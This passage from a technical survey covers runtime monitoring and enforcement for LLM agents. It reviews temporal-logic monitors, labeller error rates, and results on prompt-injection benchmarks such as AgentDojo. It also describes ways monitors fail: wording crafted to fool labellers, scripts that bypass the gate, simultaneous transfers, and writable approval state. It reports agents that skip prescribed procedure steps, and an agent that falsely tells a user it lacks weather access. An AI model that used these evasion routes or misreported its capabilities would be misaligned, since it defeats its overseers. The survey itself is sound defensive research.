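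The bank can fix the view by keeping the task number or by running a separate monitor for each task. Whether the condition holds also depends on H. If the bank's software allows only one task per session and starts a new log for each, history B can't occur, so the view without task numbers is sufficient.

A monitor needs only the information required to check its rules. If trusted software checks the customer's credentials and ties the approval to the right task, the monitor needs only the result of that check, so the bank can keep passwords and personal details out of the monitor's input. To check a rule about where a report is sent, the monitor needs either the destination or a label such as "outside the company".

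Bollig describes a related condition from fault diagnosis that allows the monitor some delay. A diagnoser must raise an alarm within D steps after a fault and never raise one in a run without a fault. No such diagnoser exists if a faulty run still looks like a fault-free one D steps after the fault. In the example with two tasks, a bank statement that lists the task number might arrive three steps after the payment. With D = 3, the monitor could then identify the unapproved payment, though too late to stop it.

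### Lost, reordered and corrupted events

Even when the monitor's view is sufficient, events can be damaged before they reach it. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson, Logan and Standefer, 2026) models four kinds of damage: an event is lost, two neighbouring events swap places, one event changes into another, or an event is duplicated. The paper mentions a Mars mission whose messages sometimes arrive out of order. A property is immune to a kind of damage if that damage can't change whether the property holds. The approval rule `G(send_money → O approved)` is immune only to duplication.

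| Damage | Example | Effect on the approval rule |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | the record of an approval disappears | false alarm |
| Reordering | an approval arrives just after the transfer that it preceded | false alarm |
| Corruption | a customer's question turns into an approval | possible missed violation |
| Repetition | an approval or a transfer appears twice | none |

Immunity depends on the rule, so making a rule stricter can remove it. If each approval covers only one transfer, a second copy of the same transfer counts as a violation. Corruption matters most for text logs because a labelling mistake is a form of corruption. It replaces the true set of propositions at one step with a different set.

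### Soundness with perfect labels

Alamdari and colleagues present a monitor called TRAC (Temporal Rule Assessment and Compliance), which passes each step to a labelling function and updates the rule by progression. They prove that it is sound for every LTL formula and finite history. If TRAC returns "violated", no continuation of the history can satisfy the rule, and if it returns "satisfied", none can violate it.

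The theorem assumes a perfect labelling function, which never assigns an incorrect proposition or omits a relevant one. It therefore leaves out the hardest part of monitoring text, which is labelling it correctly. The assumption may be reasonable for a rule about one button in a banking app, but it isn't for a rule about what customers meant.

Small error rates add up over a long run. Take the rule `G ¬p`, "never p", where p might be "the agent reveals a password". Suppose p never happens, but the labeller wrongly reports it at 1% of steps, and its errors are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm in 100 steps is

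1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

After 1,000 steps, a false alarm is practically certain. To keep the risk below 5% over 100 steps, the labeller could make such an error only about once in 2,000 steps.

The same 1% error rate affects other rules differently. Suppose the agent makes an unapproved transfer at step 20. A false `approved` label at any step up to then hides the violation, and the chance of at least one such label is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. If the labeller instead misses 1% of real approvals, a transfer with one approval has only a 1% chance of causing a false alarm for that reason. The bank therefore can't predict a monitor's reliability from a single accuracy figure. It would need separate rates of false and missing labels for each proposition, and would have to combine them using the formula.

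Real errors are unlikely to be independent. A language model that misreads an unusual phrase will probably misread it each time it occurs. If all the false labels fall in a few runs with odd wording, far fewer than 63% of runs have a false alarm. But an attacker can deliberately use wording that fools the labeller, so the average error rate is a poor guide to how often the labeller will fail under attack.

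The bank could reduce random errors by labelling each step three times and taking the majority label. If the errors are independent, this lowers the false-label rate from 1% to 0.03% and the chance of a false alarm in 100 steps from 63% to about 3%. Voting does not correct a mistake that the model repeats all three times.

A monitor has no correct labels to check against at runtime, whether it is watching an agent or a pedestrian detector. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) lists three indirect checks, which are comparing with other sensors, comparing between frames, and examining how the network reached its decision. For approvals, the bank could use another source, such as its own confirmation page, and then it might not need the message.

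Another approach is to leave doubtful labels undecided. Kallwies, Leucker and Sánchez (2022), in *Symbolic Runtime Verification for Monitoring under Uncertainties and Assumptions*, treat an unknown value as a variable and continue to calculate with it. Suppose it's unclear whether a customer's message was an approval. The monitor can store the answer as x. If the agent then makes a transfer, the verdict on that transfer is "allowed if x is true". A later, clear approval would allow further transfers whatever x is. If the customer later explains the original message, the monitor can also settle the verdict on the first transfer. For true-or-false values, Kallwies and colleagues show how such a monitor can draw every conclusion that the full record supports while using constant memory. The bank still has to decide what the agent may do while x is unknown.

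### Language models as labellers and as judges

Developers could also skip the labels and have a language model judge the whole log. Alamdari and colleagues compared this with TRAC, using logs from language-model agents in three text-based environments.

- In IPC-Trucks, a logistics problem from a planning competition, an agent delivers 20 packages with one truck. It has 27 rules to follow, such as delivering package 2 before package 1.
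- In TextWorld, a cooking game, there are four rules. One allows the agent to take the knife only if it cuts something within the next four steps.
- In ScienceWorld, an agent performs simple science experiments. One rule requires it to go through a door in the step right after opening it.

The agents received the rules but sometimes broke them. Four kinds of auditor looked for the violations. The simplest was a judge model that received the log and the rules in English. A second judge also received examples of compliance and violation for each rule, and a third received those examples and a perfect list of the propositions that were true at each step. The fourth was a version of TRAC that uses a language model as its labeller and restores each rule after a verdict.

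The measure was the F1 score, which combines precision, the share of reports that are correct, with recall, the share of actual cases that the auditor reports:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a log contains 10 violations and an auditor reports 12, of which 8 are real, its precision is 67%, its recall 80% and its F1 score 0.73. Alamdari and colleagues averaged the scores over 40 runs.

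TRAC with a language-model labeller had the highest scores. Even with small labellers, it did better than the largest judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, so an auditor may not need an expensive model. Giving the judges perfect propositions didn't reliably improve their scores, even though they no longer had to recognise the events. Their remaining difficulty was relating events at different steps to the rules.

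Alamdari and colleagues also measured how often the labellers assigned propositions correctly.

| Labeller | IPC-Trucks | TextWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77% | 87% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79% | 98% | 98% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 79% | 98% | 99% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 98% | 98% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78% | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78% | 99% | 99% |

The paper calls the models highly effective labellers, which is fair for two of the environments. But in IPC-Trucks, every model was wrong more than a fifth of the time. The six models differ greatly in size yet had almost the same accuracy, so their errors probably have a common cause. One possible cause is the prompt, which asks whether an action uses an item or performs an activity. Some of the truck rules depend on which parts of the truck are free, which in turn depends on earlier loading and unloading.

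TRAC placed first in IPC-Trucks despite so many wrong labels either because the judges were worse or because many of those labels didn't affect a verdict. This doesn't show that its verdicts there were reliable.

The comparison also favours TRAC because the correct answers came from TRAC itself, run with perfect labels. TRAC with a language-model labeller used the same formulas and restarted the same way after a verdict, so only its labels could make it wrong. A judge could also lose points by reading an English rule differently from the formula. In the knife example, an agent takes the knife and hasn't cut anything four steps later. A judge might assign the violation to the step where the agent took the knife or to the fourth step after it. Alamdari and colleagues anticipated this and specified in the English rule that the violation must be reported at the later step. This reduces the problem,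 but independent human verdicts on a sample of logs would have been a better standard.

The judges also had a demanding task, because their prompt asked for a result for every action in one answer. Delivering 20 packages takes more than fifty actions, and the judge had to check each one against 27 rules, which adds up to well over a thousand decisions. An auditor who relies on judges could ask about one rule at a time. The judge could also write a short program to check the order of events. Alamdari and colleagues name such generated monitors as future work.

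The text-game environments were also easy because agents issue short commands, such as taking a knife, whereas the bank's customers write what they like. An accuracy of 98% on game commands is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on customer replies such as "Yes, I saw it. Is it correct?"

### Longer gaps and more rules

To isolate the judges' difficulty with order, Alamdari and colleagues generated artificial logs with lines such as "Observed a red oval (number 19) alongside a deer". The events were random, so a model could not rely on knowing, for example, that a payment usually follows an invoice. The labels were obvious from the text. The models had no tools and only had to decide whether the complete log satisfied a rule. Half the logs did, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

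The simple rule required an event A and, at some later step, an event B:

`F(A ∧ X F B)`

The complex rule had the same structure but more stages, with a choice between two events at each of four points. It permitted 16 sequences, all ending in the same event.

As the gap between A and B grew from 1 to 1,000 steps, smaller models began to fail at about 10 steps, and their accuracy fell to nearly 50%. The strongest models stayed accurate on the simple rule but declined on the complex one. Accuracy also fell when the models had to judge up to 20 rules at once or when each step described more objects, though for the strongest models this happened mainly with complex rules.

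Unclear wording doesn't seem to be the main cause. In a further test, the models received seven kinds of rule in everyday English, in precise English, and in precise English with the LTL formula. No version was reliably better than the others.

The gap makes no difference to a monitor with correct labels. After A, it only has to record that B must follow, whether that takes one step or a thousand. Alamdari and colleagues left TRAC out of this test because it would make no mistakes with correct labels. The experiment is evidence against asking a model to check long logs by reading alone. It doesn't show that a judge with tools would fail, because a language model that can run code could perform the same calculation on such regular sentences.

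### Tests with a newer model

The newest models in these experiments, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025, and later models may handle longer gaps. Sistla and colleagues made a more recent comparison, although it concerns security rules for coding agents. They tested Auto Mode, a feature of the coding agent Claude Code in which a language model, in this case Claude Sonnet 5, reviews each command before it runs. One version of the reviewer had only its standard instructions, and the other also had Tether's policy.

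| Recorded runs | Monitor | Attacks detected | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Tether | 199 of 199 | 5 of 218 (2.3%) |
| | Auto Mode | 173 of 199 (86.9%) | 77 of 218 (35.3%) |
| | Auto Mode with policy | 164 of 199 (82.4%) | 32 of 218 (14.7%) |
| LinuxArena | Tether | 145 of 145 | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |
| | Auto Mode | 142 of 145 (97.9%) | 78 of 1,372 (5.7%) |
| | Auto Mode with policy | 143 of 145 (98.6%) | 23 of 1,372 (1.7%) |

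On MonitoringBenchHonest, Tether was clearly better. On LinuxArena, the language model with the policy missed two attacks but flagged only a third as many harmless runs. A company that has to investigate every alarm might prefer that result. Auto Mode could also give different verdicts on the same run when Sistla and colleagues repeated the test.

Tether's perfect detection rate comes from a comparison that included only runs in which Tether could record and interpret every action. This left out attacks that can be detected only by inspecting content, where a language model has the advantage. Sistla and colleagues also revised their policy repeatedly after trying it on runs from these collections, so the results don't show how well it would work on unfamiliar tasks.

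Other evidence suggests a smaller difference between formal monitors and language-model judges. Xiao and colleagues, two of whom are affiliated with the company Sponsio Labs, tested ContrAgent on four benchmarks and describe it only as "competitive" with these judges and other safeguards. They claim its advantages are speed and reproducible verdicts.

Part of Tether's lead comes from its access to system calls. Auto Mode reviewed the text of each command and missed attacks hidden inside scripts, while Tether had access to the system calls those scripts produced. To measure how much the formal rules contribute, researchers could give a language model judge the same list of events that Tether derives from the system calls. Sistla and colleagues did not include this comparison.

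## Detection and false alarms on recorded agent runs

Kekatos and colleagues wrote five general rules, not tailored to any benchmark's tools, and replayed stored logs from three public collections through MonPoly. These rules are closer to what a company could use on its first day than Tether's policy, which its designers revised on runs from their test collections. Replaying stored logs shows how often a rule would have raised an alarm, but not what an agent would have done after a blocked call.

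### The rules and the recordings

Each rule requires an approval before one kind of risky action, such as deleting something or moving money. The labelling function classifies tools by keywords in their names. For example, it counts a tool as destructive if its name contains "delete" or "cancel", and as an approval if its name contains "confirm" or "approve".

The bank agent's two runs come from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the data that an agent reads. Its four suites of tasks cover banking, Slack, travel and office work. The main results use recordings of GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The recordings include 123 harmless runs and 6,680 runs with an attack, and the attack succeeded in 1,931 of those.

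STAC contains 483 attacks and no harmless runs, so it can't be used to measure how often the rules flag harmless runs. R-Judge contains 571 records of agents at work, 301 unsafe and 270 safe. Trained annotators assigned and cross-checked these labels (*R-Judge*, 2024). The records are short, averaging 2.6 turns and 206 words (*AgentAuditor*, 2025).

### How many runs the rules flagged

On GPT-4o's runs, at least one rule flagged 1,354 of the 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%). The *benign firing rate*, the share of harmless runs on which a monitor raises an alarm, was 29.3% (36 of 123). Its 95% confidence interval is wide, from 22.0% to 37.8%, because there were so few harmless runs.

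| Action that needs an approval | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting or cancelling | 15.9% | 4.1% |
| Switching off a protection | 0% | 0% |
| Moving money | 26.8% | 13.0% |
| Sending data out | 27.9% | 10.6% |
| Changing a device or setting | 16.2% | 6.5% |
| Any of the five | 70.1% | 29.3% |

The rule about protections never raised an alarm because AgentDojo has no tools that switch protections off. The other rules overlap, so their shares add up to more than the total.

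AgentDojo also includes recordings of other models. Across 22 sets of recordings without added defences, detection ranged from 48.4% to 91.7% and the benign firing rate from 16.7% to 34.8%. The GPT-4o figures are therefore a poor guide to the rates for any particular newer model.

Results also differed greatly between the suites.

| Suite | Attacks that succeeded | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
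|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 40.1% | 97.4% | 79.2% |
| Slack | 60.9% | 63.9% | 15.4% |
| Office work | 19.9% | 62.9% | 21.7% |
| Travel | 9.3% | 16.5% | 11.1% |

In banking, the rules flagged nearly every successful attack. They also flagged 19 of the 24 harmless runs, because users often ask a banking agent to pay someone. These 19 runs were more than half of all false alarms.

The true false-alarm rate for ordinary requests may be lower than 29.3%. The rules flagged 938 of the 4,749 runs in which an attack failed, or 20%. Kekatos and colleagues describe a harmless run as one user task without an attack, but there are 123 harmless runs and *AgentDojo* (2024) lists only 97 tasks. The extra runs may be repeats, or they may be attackers' goals given to the agent as ordinary requests to check that it could achieve them. Such requests would consist mostly of risky actions, which would raise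 the rate.

On STAC, the rules flagged the final, harmful step in 347 of the 483 chains, or 71.8%. Nearly all of the 136 misses end in an action that none of the five rules covers, such as a change to a spam filter or a calendar. In about 29% of STAC's cases, the harm lies in the content of a text, and the rules can flag these only if the agent sends the text somewhere.

The rules hardly worked on R-Judge, where they flagged 23.6% of unsafe records and 16.3% of safe ones. Of the 115 records with an alarm, 62% were unsafe, compared with 53% of the whole collection, so an alarm is only weak evidence that a record is unsafe. Most of the unsafe records involve problems such as leaked private information or bad advice, which don't produce a distinctive order of tool calls.

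### How early the alarm came

Kekatos and colleagues also measured when the first alarm came.

| First alarm | AgentDojo, successful attacks | STAC |
|---|---|---|
| Before the final harmful call | 52.4% | 11.8% |
| At that call | 17.7% | 61.5% |
| Never | 29.9% | 26.7% |

When an alarm came before the harmful tool call on AgentDojo, the median lead was one call and the longest was 13. An alarm raised at the harmful call is in time to stop it only if the surrounding software holds each call until the monitor gives its verdict.

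The 52.4% may overstate how often the monitor detected an attack early. An alarm before the attack counts as early detection even if it was triggered by something the user requested. If a user asks the agent to pay the rent and an attacker then tricks it by email into sending him money, the rent payment sets off the alarm before the theft begins. A person who investigated that alarm might see a legitimate payment and let the agent continue.

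### When attacks are rare

In the recordings, successful attacks outnumber harmless runs by about sixteen to one. A real bank would expect the opposite. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that this makes the false alarm rate the limiting factor for systems that look for intruders in computer networks. The same calculation applies to agents. Let p be the share of runs with a successful attack, d the share of those that the monitor flags, and b the benign firing rate. The share of alarms that are real is

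p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·b).

Suppose one run in 1,000 contains a successful attack and the rates from AgentDojo hold. Out of 100,000 runs, 100 contain a successful attack, and the monitor flags 70 of them. It also flags about 29,200 of the 99,900 harmless runs, so only about one alarm in 400 is real.

| Runs with a successful attack | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | about 1 in 5 |
| 1 in 100 | about 1 in 42 |
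| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 420 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 4,200 |

If one run in 1,000 were an attack and the monitor fired on 20% of harmless runs, the same rate as on failed attacks, about one alarm in 280 would be real. Better detection would hardly help. If a monitor flagged every attack but still flagged 29.3% of harmless runs, about one alarm in 290 would be real.

For half of the alarms to be real at that frequency of attacks, the rules could flag at most about 0.07% of harmless runs, or one in 1,400. AgentDojo is too small to show that a monitor meets that limit. A tester would need about 4,300 harmless runs with no alarms to show it with 95% confidence.

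Kekatos and colleagues conclude that their general rules suit triage (selecting runs for human review) but not automatic blocking. Even triage looks doubtful when attacks are this rare, because reviewers would have to read almost three runs in ten and would still miss 30% of the attacks. In one of its two test collections, Tether flagged every attack and 2.3% of the harmless runs. At those rates, about one alarm in 24 would be real, and a small team could review the alarms if the agent does not run too often.

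### A list of risky actions

None of the AgentDojo runs contains an approval, so every rule becomes a ban on one kind of action. Alarms then depend only on which tools the agent calls, and the labelling function recognises those by name.

This makes the keywords decisive, and the original list contained two mistakes. The approval keywords included "ack", for "acknowledge", which also matches "Slack", so `invite_user_to_slack` and `remove_user_from_slack` counted as approvals. Each of these 595 calls switched off the rules for the rest of its run. Because of the keyword "transaction", the labeller also counted looking up past payments as moving money. Before Kekatos and colleagues corrected these mistakes, detection was 61.6% and the benign firing rate was 31.7%. They had settled on the keywords before measuring any results, so the corrections depart from that plan, but they report the figures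 from before and after.

They also compared the corrected labels with handmade labels for 54 tools, and the two sets agreed on the main category of 47. Replacing the keyword labels of those tools with the handmade ones raised detection on AgentDojo to 79.9%, but it also raised the benign firing rate to 43.9%. The more accurate labels raised both rates because the rules still could not distinguish a theft from a payment that the user wanted.

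### Rules that use data

Kekatos and colleagues compared the general rule on payments with the payee rule, which flags only transfers to accounts that have not appeared in a sender or recipient field. For office work, they wrote a similar rule that flags an email only if its recipient has not appeared in a field such as a contact list or a calendar entry.

| Suite | Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
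|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | any payment | 79.2% | 44.0% (11 of 25) |
| Banking | payment to an unknown account | 70.0% | 24.0% (6 of 25) |
| Office work | any sending of data | 42.5% | 15.2% (7 of 46) |
| Office work | email to an unknown address | 39.2% | 10.9% (5 of 46) |

These rates are lower than those for all five rules together because each row covers a single rule. In banking, the payee rule removes almost half of the false alarms and loses about a ninth of the detections. These results assume that the attacker can't plant an entry that makes the account look familiar.

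Five fewer false alarms in 25 runs could be specific to GPT-4o, so Kekatos and colleagues repeated the comparison on other models' recordings. The payee rule lowered the false alarm rate in 20 of 22 sets and left it unchanged in two. The median reduction was 8 percentage points, much less than GPT-4o's 20. When they pooled all the harmless runs, the payee rule removed 75 alarms from 700 banking runs, a reduction of about 11 points, and added none. The size of this reduction is more useful than the high statistical significance they report, because the payee rule only flags payments that the general rule also flags and so could not have added an alarm.

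The benefit shrinks further when the other rules are also used, because a run triggers an alarm if any of the five rules flags it. With both data-aware rules in the full set, the benign firing rate over all four suites fell from 29.0% to 24.2%, while detection fell only from 69.9% to 69.4%.

If a bank used the payee rule alone, and one run in 1,000 contained a successful attack, about one alarm in 340 would be real, which is little better than one in 420. The payee rule is still a clear improvement for an honest customer, who can make most payments to regular recipients without an alarm. But to make alarms worth investigating, the bank would need rules that use more information, especially about what the customer approved.

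### Logs without approvals

Kekatos and colleagues therefore checked what the three collections record.

| Information in the log | AgentDojo | STAC | R-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit approval | 0% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| Recipient or payee | 38.8% | 58.4% | 5.8% |
| Object of the action | 36.4% | 34.2% | 47.3% |
| Clock time | none | none | none |
| State before and after an action | none | none | none |

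AgentDojo's runs contain no user approvals, so better labelling can't recover them. Each run has one message from the user, which states the task, and the agent then works alone. An approval is a reply to something the agent proposes, so the user never has a chance to give one. None of AgentDojo's 68 tools prompts the user for approval either.

Users in STAC do reply, sending an average of 2.6 messages per chain. A search of these messages for words that grant permission found 39 chains with an approval, while a search of tool names found six. The approval came before the harmful step in only three of the 483 chains. STAC's attacks insert that step without returning to the user, so a missing approval could be informative here.

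The approvals might be missing because people don't give them in a form that a program can find. To test this, Kekatos and colleagues applied the same search to τ-bench, a benchmark with no attacks. Its agent serves simulated customers of a shop or an airline and must get a customer's confirmation before it changes an order or a booking. Customers send an average of seven messages per conversation. The search found an approval before the change in 1,039 of 1,980 conversations, or 52.5%. Each of these approvals responded to a message in which the agent had called no tool, so it was a reply to a proposal.

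The agents made a change in 88.7% of the conversations, so the search found no prior approval in about two fifths of those with a change. The agent may have skipped the confirmation in some of these, while in others the customer may have agreed in words the search missed, such as "Fine by me". A person would have to read the conversations to tell.

An approval rule could catch errors that τ-bench's own scoring misses. *τ-bench* (2024) computes its score from the final database state and the agent's messages, and acknowledges that an agent could receive a full score after processing a return that the customer never confirmed. But τ-bench has no labelled attacks, so it can't show how many attacks a monitor would detect. Kekatos and colleagues suggest combining its conversations with AgentDojo's attacks. This would be the most useful next experiment, because the approval rules could then check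 whether approval was given earlier in the run.

### Twelve fields for a log

Kekatos and colleagues also propose a minimum set of fields for each event in an agent's log. The bank could use them as follows.

| Fields | What the bank could check |
|---|---|
| `actor`, `tool`, `action`, `object`, `recipient` | who did what, and which account received the money |
| `timestamp` | whether a consent is less than 24 hours old |
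| `approval_id` | whether a payment has its own approval |
| `session_id` | whether a payee was known before the current session |
| `source`, `trust_domain` | whether an account number comes from the bank's records or from an email |
| `state_before`, `state_after` | whether an action changed a setting such as a payment limit |

They consider these fields easy to record because the software around the agent has all of them when the agent calls a tool. That is plausible for the time and the session number. But Kekatos and colleagues point out that an approval number exists only if the application asks the customer for approval, so some developers would have to redesign the conversation as well as the log. The list also has no separate field for an amount, which the bank needs to stop an approval for forty euros from being used for four hundred.

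Rules with time limits were tested on 1,400 short synthetic traces, about half of them violations, and MonPoly gave the correct verdict on every one. Because the traces were written to fit the rules, this result shows that the software handles time limits correctly, but not that such rules would detect attacks.

### Right answers by the wrong procedure

An agent can also break a rule without any attacker. AgentLTL, a framework that Elkoussy and Perez published in July 2026, measures how often this happens when agents must follow a prescribed procedure. Its twelve kinds of task take between 2 and 50 calls and use artificial tools that do simple arithmetic. In one task, the agent fetches a list of numbers, passes the even ones to `tool_b` and the odd ones to `tool_c`, and adds up the results with `tool_d`.

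For each task, a program works out a correct sequence of calls and derives rules from it about the order of calls, their number and their arguments. Each rule has a weight, and a run's compliance score is

C = 1 − (weight of the broken rules / weight of all the rules).

An agent can commit a serious violation and still get a high score. In a sample task with a total weight of 46.5, an agent that breaks only a sequence rule with a weight of 4 scores 0.91. The share of sequence rules that the agents satisfied is therefore more informative than the overall score. Seven models did 360 runs each, and nothing blocked their calls.

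| Model | Correct answers | Sequence rules satisfied | Compliance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 98.9% | 62.2% | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94.4% | 15.3% | 0.74 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 82.8% | 45.0% | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 55.6% | 11.9% | 0.60 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 50.8% | 29.2% | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 43.3% | 68.6% | 0.87 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 32.5% | 11.1% | 0.62 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro almost always reached the right answer but rarely followed the prescribed order. Qwen3-Next-80B followed the order more often than any other model but got most answers wrong. A test that checks only answers would rank DeepSeek far ahead, which would be misleading for a job where the order matters.

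How much the order matters depends on the task. According to Elkoussy and Perez, one common shortcut is to make several calls in a single step instead of one after another. This is harmless for independent sums, but if the bank agent requested approval and sent the money in the same step, the approval would serve no purpose. The rules come from one correct sequence per task, so they may also penalise a different but equally good order. The results show that models often depart from a procedure, but not how often they would skip a step that protects someone.

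In a second experiment, Elkoussy and Perez collected 1,917 runs from three models. The agents answered questions about where a function or class is defined in 16 public collections of Python code. The rule required every file path and name in the answer to have appeared in a file the agent had read. With the ordinary prompt, Qwen3.5-397B gave a correct answer that broke the rule in 49.7% of runs and Gemma-4-31B in 48.8%. Neither model gave any correct answers that followed the rule.

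Elkoussy and Perez take this as a sign that the models answered from memory. Some of their data suggests otherwise. With the ordinary prompt, correct answers that broke the rule made up 51.3% of runs on little-known code and 22.9% on famous code, although a model should remember famous code better. The paper's main text reverses this trend, but its appendix reports it correctly. Famous projects also tend to be larger, which makes their functions harder to find, so the comparison doesn't rule out memory. The rule is also flawed because it doesn't count file names that the agent saw in a directory listing, so an agent that finds the right file in a listing and names it without opening it breaks the rule.

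A stricter prompt told the models to answer only from what they had read or to say they didn't know. More runs then satisfied the rule, but for Qwen3.5-397B, 91.7% of those runs were refusals. A refusal can't break the rule because it names no files or functions, so anyone who uses such a rule to measure reliability would have to count refusals separately.

### Handovers between agents

*An Approach to Checking Correctness for Agentic Systems* (2025) applies temporal rules to a team of three agents from a Google tutorial. The main agent answers questions about the weather and hands greetings and farewells to two others. Software called Oroboro receives an event before each tool call and checks three rules about handovers. In LTL, the rule for greetings would be:

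`G(to_greeting → X(say_hello ∧ X to_weather))`

After a handover to the greeting agent, the next call must be the greeting, and the one after that must return control to the weather agent.

A user asked for a greeting and the weather, and then named New York. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran the greeting, farewell and weather agents, none of ten runs broke a rule. When Llama 3.2, a model small enough for a laptop, ran the greeting and farewell agents, three of ten runs broke a rule. In the paper's example, the greeting agent said hello and then handed control to itself instead of the weather agent. The rule raised one alarm at that call and a second when no greeting followed the handover.

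The greeting agent also told the user that it had no access to current weather data, although another agent had a tool for retrieving it. The rules could not flag this misleading reply because they check only tool calls.

Ten runs per version are too few to compare the models. If both versions had the same underlying error rate, all three failures would still occur in the Llama version about one time in ten. The Claude version had no failures in ten runs, but its error rate could be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. The scripted user never said goodbye, so every run satisfied the farewell rule without testing it.

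## Blocking a violation before it takes effect

In the attacked banking run, a monitor with the payee rule can recognise the theft at the `send_money` call. *Runtime enforcement* means using a monitor's verdict to block or change an action before it takes effect. A monitor can check some rules that it can't enforce. For the rules it can enforce, prevention depends on the software between the agent and its tools.

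### Monitors that can only halt a system

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that observe a system's steps and stop the system when its next step would break a rule. Firewalls and most protection mechanisms in operating systems belong to this class. He proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties, in which every violation shows after finitely many steps. His argument rests on three limits:

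1. The monitor observes a single run, so the rule has to judge each run on its own.
2. The monitor doesn't know what the system will do next. If a run breaks the rule now, the monitor must stop it, even if a later step would have put things right. The rule therefore can't allow a run to break it for a while and then recover.
3. The monitor has to stop a bad run after finitely many steps, so every bad run must already be bad at some finite point.

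The approval rule meets all three requirements. The rule that a stranger's email must not change whom the agent pays does not meet the first, because checking it requires comparing two runs. The rule `G(invoice → F paid)` does not meet the second, because the agent still owes money between the invoice and the payment, and a monitor that halted it then would prevent the payment.

A bank can sometimes enforce a stricter rule instead. If the agent may not make any payments after reading a stranger's email, the email's content can't affect whom it pays. But then the agent can't pay a legitimate invoice from a new supplier either. Schneider notes that the strictest rule, which permits no runs, would imply every other rule.

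Some safety properties are also unenforceable, such as the 30-day deadline for invoices, because time keeps passing after a monitor halts the agent. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait longer than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. If the limit counted the system's steps instead of seconds, a monitor could enforce it by halting the system, though this wouldn't help the person waiting.

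### Holding back and inserting actions

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, also let the monitor suppress actions and insert its own. They require that the resulting run always obey the rule and that the monitor preserve any run that already obeyed it.

Such a monitor can hold an action back, report success to the program, and carry the action out later. Suppose a bookkeeping entry must follow every transfer, so the rule is `G(send_money → F record)`. The monitor stores each transfer request until the agent makes the entry, then releases both. If the agent never makes the entry, the money never leaves the account. A monitor that can only halt can't enforce this rule, because the entry is still missing for some time after every transfer.

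Ligatti and colleagues prove that this method can enforce any *renewal property*, provided that doing nothing is acceptable and a program can decide whether a finite run is acceptable. In a renewal property, an endless run is acceptable exactly when infinitely many of its finite prefixes are acceptable. All safety properties are renewal properties, and so are some liveness properties, including the bookkeeping rule.

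The method fails if obligations always overlap. Suppose each transfer needs its own entry and the agent performs transfer 1, transfer 2, entry 1, transfer 3, entry 2, and so on. Every transfer eventually gets its entry, but at least one entry is always missing, so the monitor can never release anything. Ligatti and colleagues give the same example with a program that opens and closes resources.

The monitor also can't hold back an action if the agent needs the action's real result. For example, it can't hold back an email while the agent waits for a reply, because no reply will come until the email is sent. The bank has the same problem if the bookkeeping entry has to contain the transfer's reference number, which doesn't exist until the transfer has gone through.

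The actions a monitor can insert should also be limited. It could reasonably write a missing bookkeeping entry, but it shouldn't be able to insert an approval, because it could then satisfy the approval rule without asking the customer.

### Four conditions for prevention

Ferrando works out what has to be true of the software for blocking to succeed. Let u be the sequence of effects so far, such as completed transfers, and let x be the effect that would come next. L is the set of sequences that obey the rule. It contains the empty sequence, and if it contains a sequence, it also contains every earlier part of it. He assumes four conditions:

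1. Every effect passes through a gate, a point where the software holds the action and consults the monitor.
2. Checks and effects happen one at a time, so the gate checks x against the actual u.
3. The gate must give its verdict before the action proceeds, and it rejects every x for which ux is not in L.
4. A rejection or a failure of the monitor really does stop the action.

The proof is by induction. At the start, u is empty and therefore in L. Suppose that u is in L when the agent requests x. If the gate blocks x, u stays the same. If the gate releases x, ux is in L, because otherwise the gate would have rejected x and the software would have stopped it. Nothing else can change u, because every effect passes through the gate. The completed effects therefore obey the rule at every point in the run.

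A call that bypasses the gate breaks the first condition. Suppose the bank guards `send_money` but also lets the agent run Python scripts. A script could contact the payment server directly. Schneider warned that a system may have many ways to send a message, some well hidden, and that the rule has to cover all of them. The bank doesn't need to find every route if its payment server accepts requests only from the gate.

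Two simultaneous transfers can break the second condition. Suppose the daily limit is $10,000, the agent has already sent $4,000, and it now requests two transfers of $5,000 at the same moment. Each check adds $5,000 to $4,000, gets $9,000 and allows the transfer. The total is then $14,000. This can happen even if the log is correctly ordered, so the gate has to finish one transfer before it checks the next, or reserve the $5,000 when it allows the first.

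The third condition fails if the verdict comes late. If the software waits 200 milliseconds and then lets the payment through, a verdict of "violated" after 250 milliseconds can only help the bank recover the money. The gate's verdict may also be wrong, for example if the agent can overwrite the bit that stores whether the customer has approved. Schneider therefore requires the monitor's memory to be inaccessible to the system.

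A block can also fail after a correct and timely verdict. Ferrando's software, AgenticRV, can either hold or only observe requests made through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. In both modes it records an event before each request, but in observing mode it can't stop the request. If a bank chose observing mode by mistake, its log could show transfers as rejected even though the money had left the account.

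The proof covers only allowing and blocking. If the gate instead reduces a $12,000 transfer to $10,000, it has to check the new transfer as well, since the smaller amount might still exceed the daily limit.

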